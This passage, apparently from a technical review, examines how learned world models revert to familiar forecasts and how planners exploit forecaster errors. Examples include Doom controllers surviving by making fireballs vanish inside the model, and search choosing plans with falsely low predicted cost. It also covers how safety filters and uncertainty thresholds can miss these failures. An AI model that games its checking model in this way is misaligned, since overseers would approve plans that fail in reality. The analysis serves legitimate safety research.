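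Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, because training 25 copies was expensive, but they expect other models that learn in the same way to share the limitation. Smart Cities Dive (2026) quotes Hassanzadeh as saying that AI weather models in general have difficulty producing events that were not in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 real cyclones and found that the ones in operational use improved forecasts in several respects, with larger relative gains near cyclones than over the globe. But those models' training data still included strong storms, so the result doesn't show that they can predict events outside that data.

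### New ranges and new combinations

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, separated these two kinds of novelty more cleanly, using video models and simulated physics. The models were given the first three frames of a short video of balls moving steadily, colliding or falling, and had to generate the rest. For steady motion within the range of speeds and sizes in training, the largest model's average speed error was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring speeds off the video. Outside that range, it was 0.427. Increasing the data from 30,000 videos to 3 million and using bigger models reduced the error within the range but not outside it.

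The errors tended toward familiar cases. In one experiment, the training videos showed only slow balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast balls, with speeds from 3.75 to 4.0. Given a ball with a speed in between, the video model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled one of the two groups. For end-state conservatism, this is worse than falling back on the average speed of about 2.5, because an acceptance set drawn around the two observed groups would exclude 2.5 but accept a ball moving at 1.2 or 3.9.

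Similar training examples sometimes misled the models. One model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes reversed the direction of a slow ball moving right, perhaps because the slow ball's velocity was about as close to that of a fast ball moving left as to that of one moving right. The researchers also trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the model changed the object's shape to match its colour immediately after the given frames, turning blue balls into squares and red squares into balls.

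That last result suggests that correlations in the data could lead to wrong forecasts. If every sealed bag in a restaurant's records went into a refrigerator, a model that matches cases in this way could forecast the result of refrigeration for a sealed bag left on a shelf. Both parts of the plan would be familiar, but the records would include no sealed bag that wasn't refrigerated.

The models did much better on new combinations of objects when they had trained on more combinations. In a more complex simulation, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept 10 of these for testing. When the larger model had trained on only 6 of the other 60, human judges found that 67% of its videos of new combinations broke the laws of physics. That figure fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with all 60. For a smaller model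 trained on the same 60, it was 24%. The larger model still did better on combinations it had seen, where only 2% of its videos broke the laws of physics.

The model also did better as gaps in the training speeds narrowed, and it filled small gaps correctly. In collisions between two balls, it predicted well for unseen pairs of speeds that the training data surrounded, but made large errors for pairs outside that region. So more data can help by covering more combinations and by extending the range of known values.

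Commercial video models are trained on much broader data. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3, when prompted for a basketball bouncing downstairs, can produce a video consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But basketballs and stairs are both common in videos, so a model could get this right by combining familiar parts. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models have learned regularities that usually agree with physics, but that the models do not enforce physical laws.

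### Imagined movement that returns to normal

None of these video experiments involved actions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used kind of world model that does include them. It is the kind used in Dreamer, a family of systems that learn to control a body from camera images. The model compresses the images seen so far into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how this list will change after each action. The system then practises inside the model, without having to act in the real environment.

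The researchers trained two variants of the model on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. They trained each variant five times per task. They then used the model to predict 50 steps, with the trained policy choosing each action from the predicted state. Finally, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones. This closely matches the comparison between f(a) and T(a).

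To find familiar and unfamiliar starting states, they measured ensemble disagreement, the spread among five small, separately trained networks' predictions of the next latent state. In each training run, they counted the ten starting states with the least disagreement as familiar and the ten with the most as unfamiliar.

In forecasts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level of forecasts from familiar states, while the real error kept growing. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore have switched off as the forecast got worse. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions from unfamiliar states improved, so the problem came from running for many steps without observations.

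Some fall in disagreement was to be expected because the researchers had picked the states where it was highest, but that wouldn't explain why the error kept growing. Error also grew in forecasts that started from familiar states, while disagreement stayed low throughout, so even a forecast that starts from a familiar state can look ordinary and be wrong.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's transitions pull its predictions towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. They plotted the imagined paths in two dimensions and, in both variants and all four tasks, saw paths from unfamiliar states bend towards the main flow of familiar ones. They caution that this analysis is qualitative and does not establish the effect. The measurements of disagreement and error are quantitative, but it is uncertain whether this pull explains why disagreement does not reliably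 track error.

The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave, on average, across 1,000 random starting states per training run, so the overestimate was not limited to unfamiliar states. The researchers attribute this to an apparent match between familiar regions and successful behaviour. That is plausible for a system that collects its own data, since it records more successful movement as it improves. It would also be a problem for a narrow goal, because the familiar outcomes would then be the ones that people approve.

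But model exploitation is another possible cause. The policy that chose the actions had learned to earn high predicted rewards by practising inside the same model, so it may have learned to seek out states where those predictions were too high. Because the experiment doesn't separate exploitation from reversion, its results on body positions are a better guide to reversion than its results on rewards.

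### Redrawing an unfamiliar scene

A forecast can go wrong before the model predicts anything. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on the more recent Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks and kept another 10 for testing. The tasks range from robot manipulation to arcade games. They use "hallucination" for an output that looks fluent and plausible but doesn't match reality, and distinguish three kinds.

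In a perceptual hallucination, the model misreads the present scene. Like the older Dreamer models, this one compresses each image and can reconstruct it from the compressed version. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, it might put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. Every later prediction then takes place in the wrong maze. The planner could find a route that reaches the goal in the forecast but runs into a wall in reality. A narrow C wouldn't catch this, because it accepts forecasts in which the agent reaches the goal in a familiar maze.

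A second kind of failure occurs when the model largely ignores the action. It predicts a believable future, but nearly the same one for every plan. Hansen and Wang tested for this by shuffling the actions. Shuffling raised the model's one-step error by 59% on ten familiar tasks but by only 12% on the ten unseen tasks, just above the level at which they count the actions as ignored. A model that failed this way would predict much the same burrito whether or not a restaurant had temperature controls.

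The third kind is an implausible event during a long prediction, such as the ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point. C might reject some of these events, but in this example the jump returns the ball to a normal position, so a check on the final state alone could miss it.

On unseen tasks, the squared error in redrawing a scene was more than 100 times as high as on familiar tasks, and the predicted videos were much less accurate than a still picture of the last frame. These figures don't measure how often the result passed for a familiar scene. The maze shows that this can happen, but a badly blurred image would also have a high error, and a narrow C would probably reject it.

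Hansen and Wang trace all three kinds to gaps in the data. To test this, they collected 50 trajectories, or recorded attempts, for each of the unseen tasks and trained the model further on them. Redrawing improved to nearly the level of familiar tasks, and the predicted videos became better than the still picture. Retraining only the part that predicts the next state barely helped, because the model first had to learn to represent the new scenes.

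The content of the new data also mattered. Recordings in which the agent did nothing fixed most of the redrawing, but a planner using the resulting model scored 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 before any new data. With recordings of people playing, it scored 0.36. These scores average only three attempts per task, but the difference makes sense, since a model would learn from recordings of an idle kitchen what vacuum bags look like but little about what happens to food cooked in them.

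An easier repair works for perception alone. Hansen and Wang tried four existing image compressors that had learned from far larger collections, and these redrew the unseen scenes about as well as the familiar ones. Misreading new scenes is therefore an avoidable defect of such models. The researchers also developed three warning signals, each of which correlated with the error of the predicted videos at a magnitude of about 0.80. They measured this on new recordings of the 200 training tasks, so the figure doesn't cover unseen tasks. All the results come from simulations and a fairly small model.

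Even on ordinary recordings, some errors are hard to tell from valid outcomes. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) studied the model DINO-WM on two navigation tasks. They trained a separate network on real movements to judge whether a predicted state could follow from the current one. When given one prediction with above-median error and one with below-median error, this network scored the worse one as less plausible 80% of the time in one environment and 69% in the other.

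Many of the errors led to states that could not occur, such as a scene where a wall had dissolved. A narrow C has some chance of rejecting those. Others led to possible states that would not follow from the actions taken, such as the agent standing in the wrong corridor. Alrasheed and colleagues note that a corrector can't tell such a state from a valid alternative future. If the wrongly predicted place is the goal, C will accept it.

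### Which models and which kinds of novelty

Berger and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence against a general tendency to predict familiar states. They examined a model that uses measured positions and speeds of the body instead of images. From an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable, with growing error and high disagreement. Such a forecast would soon leave any reasonable acceptance set, so the system would reject the plan.

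Two models can score the same on a test of one-step accuracy and still make very different long-range forecasts. Suppose a body is 10 units away from its usual state and would really stay there. A model that shrinks the distance by 10% at each step is wrong by 1 unit after the first step, and after 50 steps it predicts that the body is only 0.05 units from its usual state. A model that stretches the distance by 10% at each step is also wrong by 1 unit at first, but after 50 steps it predicts a distance of more than 1,000 units. Only the first model would let a bad plan pass the check, because it wrongly predicts a familiar end state.

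The evidence that designers should use measured states instead of images is thin. Berger and colleagues ran the measured-state model on a similar task, but in a different environment and with a different training method, and they showed selected examples. FourCastNet also predicts physical quantities, such as pressure and wind, yet it mostly reverted to familiar storms. Only a few of its runs became unstable, and when the model had been trained without strong cyclones, those were the only runs that got down to 970 hPa.

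In the cyclone study, Sun and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training and found this essential for keeping long forecasts stable. A model trained this way learns to predict normal weather from slightly abnormal inputs, which may also teach it to treat a record storm as an ordinary storm plus noise. If so, some methods that keep long forecasts stable could make reversion more likely. Nobody in these studies tested this directly.

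The evidence for reversion is therefore strongest for models that learn from images or maps of the atmosphere, and for inputs or outcomes beyond the range of the training data. It is weaker for familiar processes in new places and for new combinations of well-covered parts, which the larger video models usually predicted correctly. Models also differ in whether they fall back on the average, the nearest known case or the edge of the data, and C will accept some of these more readily than others.

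Sous vide cooking could fall on either side of this line, depending on the model's data. For the restaurant's world model, 60 °C is below every cooking temperature in its data, and the nearest familiar case is probably a toxin-free stew. If the data also included slow cooking at low temperatures and food stored in vacuum bags, the plan would be a new combination of known parts. The forecast would then be much more likely to be right, provided the records included some bags that had gone bad.

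## Experiments on planners: search that finds the forecaster's mistakes

Most experiments in the previous section tested forecasts for inputs that researchers had picked. A planner picks its own inputs, and if the argument about model exploitation is right, it will tend to pick plans that the world model overrates. Several research groups have looked for this effect by running the planner's chosen plan in a simulator and comparing the result with the forecast.

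### A game won only inside the model

An early example comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (not the 2026 survey of the same title). They recorded 10,000 games of random play in the video game Doom, in a room where monsters throw fireballs at the player, and trained a world model on the recordings. They then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. Their search method tried many settings of the controller's 1,088 adjustable numbers and favoured those that kept the player alive longest, up to a limit of 2,100 time steps.

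Some controllers survived by exploiting faults in the model. In some runs, their movements stopped the monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that the real game has no such trick.

Ha and Schmidhuber found that making the model more random made it harder to exploit. The model predicts a probability distribution over what comes next, and a temperature setting controls how randomly it samples from that distribution.

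| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers that were forecast to score almost perfectly did no better than chance. Exploitation explains only part of this failure. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the player does, so every controller looks perfect. This forecasting error would have occurred without any search. The fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because they vanished only when the controller moved in a particular way.

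### How the cross-entropy method searches

Ha and Schmidhuber searched for a controller in advance. A planner searches for a plan when it needs one, often with the cross-entropy method. Take a simulated task called TwoRoom, in which an agent has to get through a door into another room. A plan consists of 25 movements in two dimensions, or 50 numbers. With the settings that *No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes, each round of the search works as follows:

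1. Sample: draw 300 plans at random from a normal distribution, which has its own mean and spread for each of the 50 numbers.
2. Score: run the world model forward under each plan and measure the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. This is the plan's predicted cost.
3. Select: keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Refit: set the mean and spread of each number to match those 30 plans.

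The planner then repeats the round with the new distribution. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 plans without trying any of them in the real world, and it returns the final mean as its plan.

In the first rounds, the plans differ so much in quality that the search mostly selects the ones that are actually better. Once all the surviving plans look good, the differences between their scores can be mostly error, and the search then tends to select plans whose scores are too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

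*PhyLatent* (2026) documents one such case. The planner chose a plan with a predicted cost of 2.87 over one it had tried in an early round, which had a predicted cost of 55.00. When the researchers ran both in the simulator, the chosen plan had a true cost of 227.16 and the rejected plan 81.32. The rejected plan reached the goal after 22 steps, and the chosen one did not reach it in the time allowed.

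### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. Their title refers to images optimised until a classifier confidently labels them as cats, although they look nothing like cats. Optimising a plan against a world model might similarly produce a plan that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. They used released world models and ran each planner once per problem. After every round, they carried out the planner's current plan, always from the same starting state. This let them distinguish problems that the planner never solved from problems where an earlier plan worked but a later one failed.

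The clearest results came from the world model DINO-WM on the Wall task, another navigation task, with a door between two rooms. Across 148 problems, the plans' success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search continued to 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. At some point in the 30 rounds, the planner had a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%).

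Tian and colleagues used a world model called LeWM on two other tasks. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On TwoRoom, it failed on 7%. They could compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In all 82 cases, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

To see why, they carried out 50 of the candidate plans from a single round on Wall. After 10 rounds, the true difference in cost between two candidates was, on average, 85% of the predicted difference. After 20 rounds, it was only 44%. By then the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors. Tripling the number of candidates didn't significantly improve the results.

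The researchers then tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used a second planner, MPPI, which samples plans in a similar way but weights the candidates differently. Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and those seven included both planners and all three world models in the study. The other six lost 8% or less.

### Familiar forecasts for plans that fail

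A familiarity check could reject the failing plans if their forecasts looked unusual, so whether they did is the most important question for end-state conservatism. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that the planner had solved in at least one round. They checked whether any score could separate the later-round plans that still worked from those that had started to fail.

They report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working plan. Perfect separation of the two groups gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

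| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Predicted cost, or distance from the predicted final state to the goal | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Best of several other measures of unfamiliarity | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

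Distance to the training data did no better than chance at telling failing plans from working ones. The predicted final states were as close to the training data as real frames are for all but one of the failing plans on Wall and for 95% of them on Cube. A cut-off loose enough to accept real frames would therefore have accepted almost every failing plan.

This is close to a direct test of end-state conservatism, but an acceptance set contains approved results, whereas this score measures the distance to anything in the training data. That data probably often shows an agent on the wrong side of the wall. If C contained every familiar frame, many of the failures would actually have ended inside C. The system would then have made no false acceptance by its own standard, because its goal would have been too loose to specify which room the agent should be in.

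A designer who cared about the room would draw C tightly around the goal. The relevant score is then the predicted cost, which measures how far the forecast is from an approved result. It distinguished failing plans from working ones hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. An AUROC summarises all possible cut-offs, so a particular cut-off might do a little better, but there is no sign that narrowing C would reject the failing plans and keep the working ones. If the forecasts for all 148 final plans on Wall had fallen within such a C, 61% of the approved plans would have failed.

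The planner also minimised the distance to the goal for 30 rounds, while a system that only needed a forecast inside C could stop at the first plan that passed. Stopping earlier would have helped on Wall. But a system that also has to find the cheapest or fastest acceptable plan must keep searching, which makes it possible again for the search to exploit the forecaster's mistakes.

The last two rows of the table concern the plans themselves and amount to a crude check on methods. On Wall, this check worked somewhat better than any check on the forecast. It was of little use on Cube because only 3% of the actions there were outside the normal range. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. Forcing every action into the normal range reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on Cube.

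### Checking the path as well as the end

A planner that scores only the final state doesn't check the steps in between. To check them, *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) uses a second network that takes two consecutive states predicted by the world model and infers which action would lead from one to the other. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the forecast doesn't match the plan, and the planner adds a penalty.

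Tian and colleagues found a difficulty with this. Their world models predict only one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions connect the same two states. Five steps of length 1 end in the same place as one step of length 5 followed by four pauses. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average, but a network that recovered only their sum was almost perfect. The researchers therefore compare the sums. If r is the average squared mismatch over the whole plan, the planner minimises

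predicted cost + λr,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a working plan has a predicted cost of 5 and a mismatch of 1, while a failing plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 4. With λ = 1, the totals are 6 and 7, so the planner now chooses the working plan. If the failing plan's mismatch were only 2.5, its total would be 5.5 and the planner would still choose it. The penalty doesn't have to identify bad plans with certainty, but it must be large enough to outweigh their mistakenly low predicted costs.

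On Wall, this raised the final plan's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%. On Cube, the success rate rose from 0.64 to 0.79. With MPPI and the world model JEPA-WM, it rose from 0.56 to 0.94 on Wall. The researchers did not retrain the world models, and planning took at most 3.1% longer on Wall and Cube. They also tried penalising disagreement among five predictors, which gave a success rate of 0.61 on Wall.

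The repair works because it adds evidence that the predicted final state doesn't contain, but this gives up part of end-state conservatism, which was supposed to judge a plan by its result alone. It gives up less than conservative planning does, since a new combination of steps can still be accepted if each step fits its own forecast. However, the second network learned which steps fit their forecasts from the same data as the world model, so it may be no more reliable than the world model on an entirely new kind of step.

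The check also detects only differences that show up in the predicted states. Suppose a restaurant's planner proposes to leave a sealed bag on a shelf for two days, and the world model forecasts a fresh filling. If fillings in the records stayed fresh only in the refrigerator, the second network would infer refrigeration from the forecast, which wouldn't match the proposed plan. But if the bag would look the same either way, as it might even if the filling contained botulinum toxin, the network couldn't tell a shelf from a refrigerator, just as it couldn't tell five short steps from one long one.

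A planner that minimises the penalised cost searches for plans that satisfy both networks. When the researchers doubled the search on Wall from 30 rounds to 60, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, though it didn't fall on Cube. The longer search on Wall may have begun to find errors that both networks share.

An older remedy penalises unfamiliar paths directly. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a world model on about half a million steps of normal operation and used it to search for a way to raise production quickly from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The search found abrupt valve movements whose actual effects differed greatly from the forecast, and the plan broke the reactor's pressure limit.

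Their remedy uses a network trained to remove noise from short stretches of past operation. The network reconstructs familiar stretches well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the planner treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity and penalizes it. With this penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours. On a simulated running cheetah, the penalty raised the average score of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967, though scores varied by about 3,000 from run to run.

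This penalty covers states and actions along the whole path, so it is a form of conservative planning and has the same drawback. Boney and colleagues also let their system learn from its own attempts. The penalised version learned to run within a few attempts but stopped improving after about ten. They suspect that it no longer tried enough new things.

### What makes exploitation weak or strong

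Much of the Wall result came from a fault in the training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The model therefore predicted half the true movement for each action, and the failing plans used actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained DINO-WM further, the search had little left to exploit. The success of the final plan rose to 0.82, and the share of lost problems fell to 5%.

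This makes Wall a poor guide to how often planners go wrong in general. But three of the seven bad combinations involve other tasks, and one of them, the cross-entropy method with LeWM on a simulated two-jointed arm, lost 47% of the problems it had solved. The faulty model had also passed the usual accuracy test on held-out data, so a designer would have had no obvious reason to look for the fault.

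*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests can miss the problem. It proves that if every candidate's predicted cost is within g of its true cost, the plan with the lowest predicted cost is at most 2g worse than the best candidate. For example, if no prediction is off by more than 3, the chosen plan is at most 6 worse than the best one. But g is the largest error over all the candidates, not the average error that a held-out test measures. In the paper's experiments, success rates differed by 14 percentage points between training runs, and the models' one-step accuracy didn't predict which runs would do better.

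They also point out that only underestimates of cost can lead the planner to choose a bad plan. If the model overestimates a plan's cost, the planner passes it over.

The type of search also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied planners that use gradients instead of sampling plans at random. A gradient-based planner calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted cost, adjusts all the actions accordingly, and repeats. On a maze task with DINO-WM, such a planner reduced the predicted distance to the goal while the true distance stayed large. The cross-entropy method showed practically no gap between the two. When Tian and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method with DINO-WM on the same task, it lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. The method is therefore robust on that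 task, but it was not robust on Wall.

The "train-test gap" in the title is the difference between how a world model is trained and how it is used. It is trained to predict the next state in recordings of skilled behaviour, but a planner then uses it to compare action sequences that no skilled operator would try. Agrawal and colleagues tried Ross and Bagnell's remedy, which is to retrain the model on the real results of the planner's choices. Success stayed at 80% on Wall and 76% on a block-pushing task. It rose from 68% to 88% on the maze, but the retraining didn't reduce the difference between predicted and true distance.

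A different kind of training worked better, raising success to 96% on Wall and 98% on the maze. The researchers slightly changed the recorded states and actions in whichever direction most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the original next state. They attribute the improvement to a smoother predicted cost, with fewer false low points where a search can get stuck. On this evidence, adding data from the planner's own attempts isn't always enough to stop exploitation, at least with gradient-based search.

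Replanning also limits the damage. With the replanning allowed by the standard procedure for Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 0.88 of the problems by its second plan, and the round-trip check added almost nothing (0.89). Part of this improvement came from shorter searches, because the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. The first plan alone solved 0.54. On Cube, replanning raised success only to 0.70, or 0.81 with the check. In both tasks, a failed first plan does no lasting harm, so the planner can try again.

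A small amount of search can help even when forecasts are poor. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) studies robot models that generate a set of actions along with an imagined video of the result. The two don't always match. In one example, the video shows the gripper closing in on a banana, but in the actual run the banana was knocked away. The researchers generated four candidates at each decision and chose the one whose video showed the most progress. Success on ten tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 20% (10 of 50). It reached 24% when they also scored whether the actions were physically sensible and matched the motion in the video.

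Choosing the best of 4 candidates is much less likely to find a forecaster's mistakes than refining a plan through 9,000. The results fit the first part of the Wall curve, where search improved the plans for 11 rounds. But no one has found a number of rounds that is safe in every case, because the point where further search starts making plans worse depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between plans.

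### A guarantee that ends when the search begins to refine

One way to reduce exploitation is to start the search where the model is accurate. The cross-entropy method normally starts with random actions. For a four-legged robot with eight joints, random actions make the legs jerk. The model was trained on data containing coordinated walking, so its forecasts for these first candidates are already unreliable.

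In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to translate short stretches of recorded action into codes, called skills, and back. They made the codes follow the same normal distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates, so a random draw usually decodes into something resembling the recorded behaviour. Success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over three world models and four tasks. The method also moves the planner some way back towards familiar methods, because its first candidates now tend to resemble movements in the data.

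They prove a limit on the model's error for those first candidates:

average error on the first candidates ≤ average error on the training skills + B√(K/2).

B is the largest error the model can make, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of training skills differs from the one the planner samples. If the two distributions are identical, K is zero and the model is as accurate on the planner's first candidates as on its training skills. If K is 0.02, the model's average error on those candidates can be higher by at most a tenth of B.

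This guarantee covers only a single prediction step and the candidates the planner draws before it selects any. Once the planner refits its distribution to the best-scoring plans, the guarantee no longer applies directly. One selection can raise the average error tenfold, as when the planner keeps 30 of 300 candidates and those 30 contain all the error.

Couso Coddou and colleagues found a case where refining the search made planning less successful. On TwoRoom, with goals 80 steps away, a planner that drew one batch of skills and took the best candidate reached 94% of the goals. The cross-entropy method, which searched over the same skills but refined its choice over repeated rounds, reached 69%. The researchers did not establish the cause, but the drop is consistent with model exploitation.

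## Experiments on warning signals: can a system tell which forecasts to distrust?

A failing plan can have a forecast that looks perfectly ordinary, so a check on the forecast outcome alone will pass it. The natural repair is to add a second condition. The system accepts a plan a only if

f(a) lies in C, and u(a) ≤ ε,

where u(a) estimates how wrong the forecast might be and ε is the most that the designer will tolerate. A restaurant's system would then reject the sealed bags if its forecast of a wholesome burrito were little more than a guess.

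This repair depends on the score u, which has to be high when a forecast is wrong, even for plans that nobody has tried. The score also has to be low for most correct forecasts, or the system will never do anything new.

### Charging for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Their method trains a policy inside a world model, but subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

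r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here s is the current state, a is a single action rather than a whole plan, r is the predicted reward, and u is the estimated error of the model's prediction for that step. λ sets how much each unit of estimated error lowers the score. Suppose λ is 2. A familiar movement with a predicted reward of 5 and an estimated error of 0.5 scores 4. An unfamiliar movement with a predicted reward of 10 scores only 2 if its estimated error is 4, but 6 if its estimated error is 2. The method can therefore still choose an unfamiliar movement if its estimated error is low enough.

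Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalised total that a policy earns in the model is no higher than the total it would earn in reality. A policy then can't look good only because the model is wrong about it. They couldn't compute such a u for a neural network, so they trained several networks, each of which predicts the next state along with its own margin of error, and used the largest margin as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

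Later versions usually measure u by ensemble disagreement, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to training real robots from recordings. MOReL, which appeared at the same time as MOPO, is closer to the yes-or-no condition u(a) ≤ ε. According to the 2026 survey *World Models*, MOReL ends a predicted path once it leaves the region that the data cover. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar territory.

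### The car that jumps out of danger

A safety filter checks the predicted consequences of a proposed action and overrides the action if they look unsafe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe for robots that rely on camera images. They show why it is needed with a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the world model's training images never show it entering the rectangle. When the model predicts what happens if the car steers into the rectangle, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place. A filter that relied on this forecast would let the real car drive into the rectangle.

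UNISafe treats high uncertainty as a hazard in its own right. It uses five or ten small networks, depending on the task, each of which takes the current latent state and an action and predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty score is

u = H(the average of the predictions) − the average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a falling block could really land in many places and all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network is sure of a different landing place, the averaged prediction is much more spread out than any single one, and u is high. The score is meant to pick out epistemic uncertainty, whereas MOPO's score would also be high for a block that is merely unpredictable.

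The filter then checks whether the car could still avoid the known hazards and any step whose score is too high. If not, a fallback policy takes over. The filter must check every step of a forecast because, as Berger and colleagues found, disagreement can fall again later in a long forecast while the error keeps growing.

In one test, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 safe drives that never entered two outer strips of the map, and treated those strips as the hazard. They knew the car's exact dynamics, so they could calculate which states were truly unsafe, including those where it was too late for the car to turn away. They trained a separate filter with each kind of score.

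| Score used by the filter | Unsafe states rejected | Safe states accepted | Test drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the predicted state alone | 56% | 99% | 64% |
| Novelty of the state and action together | 87% | 98% | 77% |
| MOPO's score | 88% | 78% | 79% |
| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The score in the first row is the closest to end-state conservatism's check, because it depends only on whether a predicted state resembles the data. It missed 44% of the unsafe states. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to predict familiar-looking states in unfamiliar situations, as it did with the jumping car. Scores that include the action do better because they can also detect when the data contain no example of that action in that state.

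These differences would greatly change the share of accepted plans that are bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans in which half of the wrong forecasts land in C, the system accepted 90 good plans and 90 bad ones. Suppose a warning signal caught wrong forecasts as often as these filters rejected unsafe states, and passed correct forecasts as often as the filters accepted safe states. With the state-only score, the system would accept about 84 good plans and 40 bad ones, so 32% of the accepted plans would be bad. With ensemble disagreement, it would accept about 75 good plans and 4 or 5 bad ones, so about 6% would be bad.

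The benefit shrinks as the training data covers more of what can go wrong. In another test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the map, and the training data consisted of 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones. Seo and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states accepted and the share of unsafe states rejected. With no random drives, a filter that ignored uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe scored 0.84. With 500 random drives, some of which hit the obstacle, both scored 0.97.

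### What the threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of held-out examples to decide how extreme a score has to be before it counts as unusual. For the car, they used 500 drives that had played no part in training:

1. For each drive, find the score that 95% of its steps stay at or below.
2. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest.
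3. Take the 476th as the threshold.

A new drive of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 501 drives, so its result has at least a 476/501 chance, or about 95%, of being no higher than the threshold. With that probability, at least 95% of the steps in the new drive will raise no alarm.

The argument works only if the new drive comes from the same source as the other 500. An unfamiliar drive's score could rank anywhere among theirs, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. For example, if the score were zero for every step of every drive, the threshold would also be zero and the alarm would never go off, but the guarantee would still hold.

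In a less extreme case, Seo and colleagues raised the car's threshold by 0.3, and the share of unsafe states rejected fell from 95% to 43%. The higher threshold still meets the guarantee, because raising it can only reduce false alarms.

To limit missed dangers in the same way, a designer would need a representative sample of the unfamiliar plans the planner will propose, along with their real outcomes. But nobody has those outcomes before trying the plans. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that even for familiar steps, a low score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

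### Blocks and towers

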